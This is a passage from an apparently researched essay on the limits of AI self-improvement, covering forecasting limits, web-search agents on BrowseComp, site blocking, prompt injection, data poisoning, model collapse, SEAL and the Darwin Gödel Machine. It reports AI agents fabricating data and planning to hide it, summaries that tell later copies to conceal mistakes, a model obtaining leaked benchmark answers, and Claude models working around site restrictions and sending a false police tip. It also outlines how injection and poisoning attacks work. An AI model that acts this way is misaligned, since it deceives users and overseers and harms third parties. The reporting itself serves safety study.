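Recorded material can also supply some of the feedback that learning requires. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world, so even a superintelligent machine would have to learn slowly. In reply, Sotala points to chess players, who spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move and immediately check whether they were right. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, and could study a vast number in parallel. Language models already learn this way when they predict the next token. Sotala concedes that physics would probably need new experiments. The method is also limited in other fields, because records don't contain the results of actions that nobody tried.

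Even when the laws are known, calculating their consequences can take an enormous amount of computation. In quantum mechanics, a complete description of a system's electrons has to cover every combination of their positions. One unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points along each dimension, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the description takes 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists get useful answers by approximation, and an AI might find better approximations, but knowing the laws does not guarantee that every problem has an approximation that is both accurate and practical to compute.

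In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a more general claim of this kind. He argues that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that working out what they will do takes at least roughly as much computation as the systems themselves perform. This limit would apply to an AI as well as to a person, even with perfect measurements. The claim rests on a principle that Wolfram has proposed but not proved, and he also holds that irreducible systems contain many regularities that science can use.

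### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, however much computing power the forecaster has. Sotala discusses two writers, Monica Anderson and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who treat such limits as limits on intelligence itself. Lawrence argues that uncertainty builds up as people look further ahead, until more computation no longer helps. He concludes that if intelligent decisions depend on prediction, there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

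The mathematics of the simplest case is short. Suppose the initial error is e, the error doubles every D days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. The forecast horizon T, in days, is then:

T = D × log₂(E ÷ e)

Better measurement reduces e, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, so the horizon is 10 days. If forecasters measure a thousand times more precisely, the error can double about ten more times, which adds about 20 days. Adding another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement.

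The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each refinement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time. If the time gained by measuring ever smaller eddies shrinks in the same proportion, the gains are 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 and so on, for a total of only 2.7 times the first gain. Even perfectly precise measurements would then not extend the horizon beyond a fixed point, which estimates often put at two or three weeks, and the 20 extra days in the example might be unobtainable. It is still uncertain whether the atmosphere behaves this way at every scale.

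Sotala's best evidence that such limits leave room above the human level is a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events, and the best of them, the "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Sotala thinks the superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors, since at least some of them split only a few hours a day among many questions. This suggests that people can differ widely in skill within the same limits. Tetlock had earlier found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, which shows that the limits are real. The superforecasters were also human, so their results cannot show how much further a machine could go.

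Sotala's more important point is that superhuman performance does not require predicting far ahead. A chess master cannot plan a whole winning game before the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to each position. Likewise, an AI that could not make one complete plan could still adapt faster than its opponents.

The same arithmetic supports him. Each new measurement brings the error back down to e. If errors double every two days and the system measures every day, the error grows by at most about 41% before the next correction, so it doesn't matter that a forecast for next month would be worthless. This works only while observations keep arriving and the system can still change course. A system can't make these corrections if it has lost its connection, or if its plan has to succeed on the first attempt without any observations along the way.

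Sotala's reply is more about how capable an AI could become than how quickly. The conclusions of his revised manuscript do not include his earlier claim about days or weeks. He concludes there that the speed depends on how quickly better algorithms and hardware become available, and that it could be very high if a roughly human-level AI needed only scaling up and no new ideas.

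## Searching the web during a task: BrowseComp

A language model with a search tool can look up a fact during a task if some page contains it, so it does not need to have memorised the fact or to work it out. What it finds goes into the context window and leaves the weights unchanged.

The search runs as a loop:

1. The model reads the task and writes a search query.
2. The scaffold sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the context window.
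3. The model picks a result, and the scaffold adds the text of that page.
4. The model decides whether to open another page, write a new query or answer.
5. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of its progress, and the scaffold drops the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, used a simple version without compaction. Each search returned up to ten results, and the model could also open pages and run short programs. It could take up to 250 steps and had a context window of 256,000 tokens, enough for about 146 average-length web pages.

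### The benchmark

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 to test whether agents can find obscure facts. The people who wrote its 1,266 questions started each one from a short answer, then described it with clues that each fit many things but together fit only one. A typical question asks for a school and gives clues, including that it held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Checking one proposed school might take a few minutes, but someone who tried schools one at a time might have to check thousands.

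People find the questions hard. Annotators recruited for LiveBrowseComp solved 30% of them, though they could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

Models with web access can also do very badly. Scores in Wizwand's *Agentic Web Interaction on BrowseComp-EN (test)*, a collection of published results, range from 2.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a fairly small open model, to 61.5% for GPT-5. Tongyi DeepResearch, which is the same size as the Qwen model but was trained to search, scores 43.4% in Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. The two lists may use different scaffolds, but that seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. In the second list, OpenAI's Deep Research, the leading search agent when the benchmark came out, scores 51.5%, and the later ChatGPT agent scores 68.9%.

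The best scores are now above 90%. In October 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first at 92.2% and GPT-6 Astra second. The exact order means little, since another table the site cites has Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, ahead of Sol at 90.4%.

Much of this performance depends on searching repeatedly. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, reports that Opus 5 answered 35.8% of questions correctly when limited to one search turn, 66.5% when limited to five and 89.0% when limited to 25. One turn is often too few because the model learns what to search for next from the pages it reads. With the 25-turn limit, a question cost $0.99 and took 1.9 minutes of generation time on average, so the model can gain this kind of knowledge quickly and cheaply.

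### What web access adds

A model may already know some of the answers, so a high score does not show how much the web contributed. One way to check is to test the model on the same questions with and without tools.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a common benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 scored 42.7% and 60.0%, according to DeepSeek figures quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Tools therefore reduced the first model's errors by about 18% and the second's by about 30%.

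Neither comparison isolates the effect of web access. With tools, Mythos Preview could also run code, and it could work through as many as 3 million tokens by compacting its context every 50,000 tokens. Some of the gain may come from calculation or from using more compute.

A third confound is that an agent may come across benchmark answers while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers leak onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the protected answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources of leaks and had another model review every transcript.

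The leaks that Anthropic caught made little difference to the overall score. In a revised system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73%, a difference of three questions. When several agents worked together, Anthropic found 11 suspect answers. It removed the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. But the first detection system had missed the three cases behind the correction, so the improved one may have missed others.

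Models' prior knowledge is a much larger confound. LiveBrowseComp tested six models without any tools, giving each four attempts at every BrowseComp question. Individual models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. They may have memorised leaked answers, but a model with broad knowledge could also recognise the school or person from the clues.

The researchers then wrote 335 similar questions, each depending on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. They drew on sources such as film databases, lists of software vulnerabilities and earthquake records, and left out events that had made world news. People found the new questions about as hard as the old ones, solving 31%. The eleven models all scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it.

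| Questions | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| BrowseComp, best of four attempts | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 |
| BrowseComp, best of four attempts | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 |
| LiveBrowseComp | GPT-5.4 | under 2% | 43.2% | over 41 |

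The last row is probably the clearest evidence of how much web access adds, since the model had almost no relevant knowledge without it. It also likely understates what current agents can do. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on the original BrowseComp with the researchers' simple scaffold, while Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* lists 82.7% for OpenAI's own setup, and stronger models have come out since. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are smaller, perhaps because many of its questions depend more on difficult reasoning than on finding a missing fact.

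### How much fits in the window

The top-ranked model in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, has a context window of a million tokens. Compare that with a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, a plausible size for the usable text on the indexed web:

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 100,000,000

The context window holds about 570 web pages of average length out of 57 billion, or one part in a hundred million. A model that read ten times faster would fill the window sooner, but with the same number of pages.

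Choosing what to read matters far more. A search engine that returns ten results has narrowed 57 billion pages by a factor of nearly six billion, or about 32 bits of selection in the terms of Yudkowsky's argument. Most of that narrowing depends on an index that a search company built and maintains. The agent has to write a query that puts the right page among the ten results and then recognise that page.

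Having the right page in the window is still no guarantee that the model will use it. Accuracy tends to fall as the input gets longer, because the model has to pick out the relevant lines from more text. The LiveBrowseComp researchers measured a related failure in four models. After a search had returned a document that supported the correct answer, the models used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. (Evidence that a model used later than that did not count, so the true rate of use is somewhat higher.)

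### Errors, cost and missing answers

If a task needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent cannot correct a mistake, then:

probability of finishing correctly = pⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, an agent finishes 25 steps correctly 78% of the time and 250 steps only 8% of the time. Even strong models still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that people can easily solve. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions of a task. Most of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, so the result is only weak evidence about web search.

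The formula is too pessimistic for BrowseComp. It implies that more steps make success less likely, but Opus 5 did much better with more turns. A bad query usually wastes some time and money, but the agent can then try another, and the questions make a wrong answer fairly easy to spot. Checking along the way may help further. MiroMind (2026), which develops search agents, claims in a press release that checking each intermediate decision cut the number of steps by about 82% on hard BrowseComp questions and raised accuracy by 26.4 points. Errors are more likely to compound in tasks where a mistake is hard to notice or impossible to undo.

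Long searches also get expensive, because the model has to take account of everything in the window at every step. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens. After 50 steps the window holds 250,000 tokens, but the model has processed

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 6,375,000 tokens

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, the 50 steps would cost $51. Providers store the results of earlier processing and charge less for repeated text. With the 98% discount that Artificial Analysis lists for Fable 5.2, the input would cost about $3. Harder work takes longer and costs more than a BrowseComp question. Fable 5.2 averages $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task on the mix of office, coding and science tasks in Artificial Analysis' index.

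None of this helps when no page contains the answer. Every BrowseComp question has a short answer that somebody found on the public web, so a score of 92% doesn't show how agents handle questions about a company's private records or an experiment that nobody has done. LiveBrowseComp came closer to testing this by having six models search a fixed collection of documents after every document that supported the correct answer had been removed. The models got 6.2% of questions right on average, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% without search to 2.3% with it.

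The researchers conclude that the agents mostly used search to confirm their own guesses. They found that more than half of the agents' queries came from ideas in the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. This is not a fault in itself, since people who know a subject also search from guesses. The test was also harsh, because the remaining documents included some that annotators had marked as misleadingly similar to the right ones. Still, the agents often gave up correct answers when they could not find support for them. On the open web, where some pages are false and others block automated visitors, the same weakness could leave an agent with a worse answer than if it had not searched.

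### Saved notes and parallel copies

The context window limits how much a model can consider at once, but an agent can read far more than that over a task. Steel.dev's listing for Opus 4.6 describes a setup that used compaction to work through up to 10 million tokens on a question. Each summary made during compaction can lose something that matters later, such as why an earlier attempt failed. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes a way to reduce that loss in Codex, the company's coding tool. Astra keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for details the notes left out.

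Saved notes could also outlast the session, which would make the new knowledge effectively permanent even though the model's weights stay the same. The model still has to find and reread the right note each time, so a large collection brings back the problem of choosing what to read.

An agent can also divide the work among copies. A thousand copies with a million tokens each can hold a billion tokens, or one part in a hundred thousand of the 100-trillion-token corpus. Using multiple agents has improved BrowseComp scores modestly. Steel.dev lists Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as several agents working together, and the corrected scores for Opus 4.6 are 83.73% and 86.57%. Copies can follow different leads at the same time, but a query that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

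Parallel copies have done much more on tasks that divide well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* says the work took 1,000 agents. At the same rate, a single copy would have needed more than three years. The article also says that more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days. Both are the company's own demonstrations, and neither is mainly a search task.

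Combining what the copies find is harder when they are reading the web. If a thousand copies each read a million tokens and send back a 1,000-token summary, the summaries fill the coordinating copy's window and leave out 99.9% of the text. More layers of summaries would allow more copies, but each layer loses more detail. In the Fermat project, a program could check every piece of the proof the copies wrote, but the coordinator has no such program for summaries of web pages. Unless it opens the pages again, it has to trust both the summaries and their sources.

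## Blocked, false and planted pages: the web as a source

Even an agent that searches well depends on pages that other people control. Many website owners block automated visitors, and some of the pages that stay open are wrong or are meant to deceive.

### How sites keep machines out

The mildest barrier is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should stay away, and from which parts of the site. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that the file has no legal force, although all the major search engines obey it. One reason to obey is that ignoring the file gives owners a motive to take stronger measures.

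A paywall hides a page's text until the visitor pays or logs in. An agent with a subscription can read the page as easily as any other page. Public records can also cost money. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* mentions a US state agency that charges for access to its database.

A rate limit caps how many pages one visitor can request in a given time. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles. At one a second, a visitor would need 81 days to collect them all, and ten thousand copies of a model would be no faster if the site counted them as one visitor. Wikipedia also offers the whole encyclopaedia as a bulk download, which avoids the problem, but most sites don't offer one.

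Bot blocking is the strongest of these measures on otherwise open pages. Software screens each visitor's network address, browser details and pattern of requests, and either blocks visitors that look automated or gives them a test. It sometimes blocks people and lets bots through. An agent that works through its user's browser at a human pace can be hard to tell from the user.

Site owners may also treat collecting text for training differently from fetching one page for a user. According to Google's documentation, its tools generally ignore robots.txt when they fetch a page at a user's request. A site can therefore block the collection of training text and still be readable during a task.

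### How much text is off limits

Longpre and his co-authors at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group that studies where training data come from, audited about 14,000 websites. These sites had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used training collections. About 4,000 were the largest contributors, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The group used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

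The share of text from sites whose robots.txt files shut out at least one AI-related crawler entirely rose sharply in a year:

| Text | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The three full collections | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it shut out any of seven organisations. Among the largest sites in C4, those that excluded OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text. The figure was 13.3% for Anthropic, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. Search engines could therefore still index nearly all of this text, and an agent might use them to find pages that its developer's crawler could not collect.

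Terms of service were stricter, and sites whose terms restricted crawling supplied 45% of the text in C4. Longpre and colleagues observe that most crawlers ignore such terms, though the terms may give a site's owner grounds to sue.

New restrictions mainly reduce the supply of new text, since developers keep what they have already collected. News sites, which produce a lot of new text, had restricted access the most. This is awkward for an agent, because its weights are least likely to contain information about recent events.

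The audit measured what owners asked for, and owners have since gained easier ways to enforce it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites that joined its service. It also started testing a system that lets owners charge crawlers for each page. In December 2025 a group of publishers and technology companies issued the first full version of Really Simple Licensing, a standard machine-readable format for a site's terms and prices.

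In 2026, site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, block them or charge them for access, so access varies from site to site. These barriers have not stopped agents from finding obscure public facts, since the best BrowseComp scores passed 90% after Cloudflare changed its default. But such facts often appear on several sites, so an agent blocked from one can try another. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether agents can get material that only one publisher holds.

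### What agents do when a page is missing

Some agents make up information they can't get. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report on six incidents OpenAI disclosed, describes an unreleased model that was looking for revenue figures in May 2026. After several failed attempts, it invented the figures and claimed they came from the website named in its task. OpenAI found the incident ten days later.

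A made-up fact can also outlast the context window in which the model produced it, because the agent may include it in the summary it writes during compaction. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find some historical data, so it proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if the user asked. OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or other misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training that model, and in 0.27% while training the later GPT-6 Astra. Even at the lower rate, about one summary in 370, a long project that divides its reading among a thousand copies could produce several such summaries, and the copy that combines them might not notice.

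### False pages and hostile instructions

The usual defence against a false page is to check it against others. Suppose one page in ten is wrong about some fact. If three pages make their mistakes independently, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and reading the copies adds no evidence. Much of the web consists of copies, so the number of pages that agree is a poor measure of the evidence.

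A more capable reader may do better here. It can notice that three articles share the same odd phrase and probably the same source, or that a quoted figure is impossible given other things it knows, and it can look for the original document. But it can't do much with a claim that only one party can check, such as a private company's account of its own sales. As with the falling apple, reading the page more intelligently doesn't help if it would look the same whether the claim was true or false.

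Some pages contain instructions aimed at agents, an attack known as prompt injection. The text may be invisible to human visitors, and it might direct the agent to ignore its task or send out private information. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as tokens in the same context window. Developers train models to treat web page text as information, not orders, and they limit what the agent's tools can do, but these defences are incomplete. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

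Better judgement should help against these attacks too, but running more copies does not. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a page that deceives one is likely to deceive many others. Ten thousand copies reading the web also come across hostile pages ten thousand times as fast as one copy would.

### Planted training data

An agent that relies on a false page may make one bad decision, but if a developer trains a model on planted text, the effect can persist in the weights and reach everyone who uses the model.

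Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much planted text it takes to poison a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with a small number of planted documents. Each planted document contained a passage of normal text, then a short trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase appeared in its input, and write normally otherwise.

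Planting 250 documents reliably produced the fault in models of every size tested, but planting 100 did not. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of them, or 0.00016%. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. By that reasoning, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents if 250 were enough for the smallest.

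The experiment did not show whether the number stays constant for much larger models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has more than 120 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The team also did not show that 250 documents in pretraining could implant something more complicated, such as a habit of writing insecure code, or that the fault would survive post-training. They put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to publish pages, get a crawler to collect them and get them past the developer's filters.

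That last step may not be very hard. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports that some large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses, some of them on domains whose registration has lapsed. By its calculation, $60 would have bought enough of these domains to control 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million, or 0.01%.

The planted documents had no competition, because nothing else in the training text used the trigger phrase. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 pages are enough to teach a model any false claim. A false claim about a well-known subject would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. The risk is probably greater for obscure subjects, where there may be only a few accurate pages. An AI that trained itself on whatever it found online would face the same risk unless it filtered the text first.

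### Models trained on other models' writing

The web can become a worse source of training text even if nobody plants pages. As people publish more text written by models, later models learn from it, which can lead to model collapse.

Rare material can disappear quickly. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some unusual fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 documents for its successor to train on. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

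0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a rare fact appears in none of the text a model generates for its successor, the successor never learns it and cannot pass it on. Common facts are much less likely to be lost, so over many generations the text drifts towards what was already common. Real models also make errors, which their successors learn as facts.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next version on that, and repeated the process. In one example, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth generation. When the team kept a random 10% of the original human text in each round, performance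 fell only slightly.

The main reply is that developers do not have to throw away the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new data to the old. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could work out the result exactly. If E is the error of the first model, then:

error after n generations, replacing the data = n × E

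error after n generations, keeping all the data ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is 10 times E if new data replaces the old. If the old data is kept, the error is at most about 1.55 times E, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E, however many generations follow. In the paper's experiments with small language models, performance also got worse when new data replaced the old and held up when the old data was kept.

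Checking also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that selecting the better outputs with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could prevent the decline. But most claims on the web have no such verifier.

A system that learns from the internet can avoid collapse, but it would need an archive of older human text and a way to recognise or check what models have written since. Neither adds new facts about the world, so the system would still depend on people, instruments or its own experiments for those.

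### When the operator turns off the connection

An AI can also lose access to every page at once if its operator disconnects it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models acted improperly on real websites, including US government sites. The models exploited a software flaw, submitted forms they should not have and worked around restrictions on data and tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

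Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic has also changed its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions, and says the changed tools stopped every reported case in testing. That is a minimum requirement, since the company already knew about those cases. OpenAI has also turned off live internet access during training, according to Mediafax.

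These decisions show that a developer can and will disconnect its own agents when the reason seems good enough. Anthropic was well placed to do this because it controlled both the models and the tools they used to reach the web. No single operator could disconnect an agent running on computers that its developer does not control.

A model sent one of the forms, a false tip, to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The police department's system had flagged the message as spam and never forwarded it, so an ordinary filter limited the harm, while Anthropic stepped in much too late to do so.

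Cutting the internet connection also makes the agents less useful and harder to test. LiveBrowseComp showed that models can answer almost no questions about recent facts without search. An agent without live access can still use what is in its weights and any pages someone has saved for it.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. With saved pages, a company can repeat a test under identical conditions, but it cannot see how an agent handles a site that changes, blocks the agent or accepts a form the agent should not have sent. If a company tests a model only offline, the model may first face those situations while working for a customer.

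## Changing its own weights and code: SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent has to change its model's weights or its scaffold's code to permanently retain what it learns from a page without rereading the page or its notes. In 2025, two research groups built systems that make such changes to themselves. Neither system browsed the web, but the experiments show how long a round of self-improvement takes and what it depends on.

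### Training on its own notes

Fine-tuning a model on a page barely helps it remember the page. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on short passages, then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before fine-tuning. The model could understand the same passages when they were in its context window, so the difficulty was getting their content into the weights.

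The team, based at MIT, did better by having the model write study notes first. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and lists several things that follow from it.
2. The training software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software repeats this with five different lists and keeps the one that led to the best answers.
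5. After 50 passages, it trains the original model on the 50 winning lists, so that the model learns to write more notes like them.

The fifth step is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earned a reward. Here the reward is the copy's test score. The team ran two rounds of the whole procedure, then tested the model on new passages.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
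|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the two rounds | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after the two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The setting in the last column is closer to what a system learning from the web would have to do, because one set of weights has to hold the information from all the passages. The 200 passages came with 974 questions, and SEAL got about 108 more of them right than the unmodified model did, but it still got more than half wrong.

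The wording of the instruction mattered as much as the training. When Zweiger and colleagues told the untrained model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways, it scored 49.4%, better than it had after two rounds of training with lists of implications. One round of training with the new instruction raised the score to 55.3%, and a second raised it only to 55.6%. For three of the five instructions they tried, the score rose by less than a point or fell in the second round.

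Each trial update, including the test, took 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 trials took about six hours on two H100s, a type of data-centre chip. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the two rounds would cost only about $72. Learning was far slower than reading. Reading a 150-token passage takes 0.015 seconds at 10,000 tokens a second, so a trial update took 2,000 to 3,000 times as long, though part of that time went on the test.

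A follow-up paper, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), makes a distinction that matters for recursive self-improvement: each update puts a passage's facts into the weights but isn't meant to make the model better at absorbing the next passage. In SEAL, only the fifth step does that, and its benefits mostly levelled off within two rounds. The follow-up has the model write its own instructions for the notes, giving it control over one of the choices that mattered most.

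Zweiger and colleagues also tested whether SEAL could add a capability. They gave a one-billion-parameter model a few solved examples of a visual puzzle, and it chose how to vary the examples and which settings to use when training on them. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, up from 20%. But the team used only eight test puzzles, all of which they had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. When people made these choices instead, the model solved all eight.

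### Forgetting earlier material

A permanent update is much less useful if the next one damages it. Neural networks are prone to this damage because the same weights store many different things. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. Its answer to question A is the sum of the weights, and its answer to question B is the first weight alone. The correct answers are 10 for A and 1 for B.

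Training on A raises both weights to 5, which gives the right answer. Training on B then lowers the first weight to 1, and the answer to A falls to 6. Weights of 1 and 9 would have given the right answer to both questions, and training on the two together would have produced them.

Updating a model on new material can make it forget what it learned earlier, and researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues tested for this by updating a model on one passage after another and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually over eight updates but did not collapse. The team had taken no steps to prevent forgetting, so better methods might improve on this result.

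According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw the problem in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget more. Developers reduce it by mixing old training material with new, which also works in the two-weight example. To do this, a system has to keep its old material and use computing power to train on it again.

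Another common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. This takes little compute and protects the base model, but Transformer reports that it cannot make large changes to a model's skills. SEAL's updates used extra weights like these, and the model's performance on earlier passages still fell as it made further updates.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

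Their system starts with a simple coding agent, a Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views files or overwrites them whole. The model's weights never change. The system keeps an archive of agents and adds to it like this:

1. The software picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
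3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system favours parents that score well and have few working offspring. If a is the share of tasks an agent solved and n is its number of working offspring, then its chance of being the next parent is proportional to

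1 ÷ [(1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × (1 + n)]

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working offspring gets a value of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent next. This keeps the search from focusing entirely on one early success. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run using o3-mini for the tests raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%.

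The useful changes were ordinary software engineering. The agent gained a tool for replacing a specific piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best one. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more computing power per task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run.

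Testing limited how fast the Darwin Gödel Machine could improve. Ord says designing a better scaffold can take seconds. This is true of writing the code, but each of the 80 agents took about eight hours to write and test, with two in progress at a time. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 agents could still edit code and so qualified for this test. Testing them would cost about $14,000, nearly two thirds of the budget.

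### How much came from self-improvement

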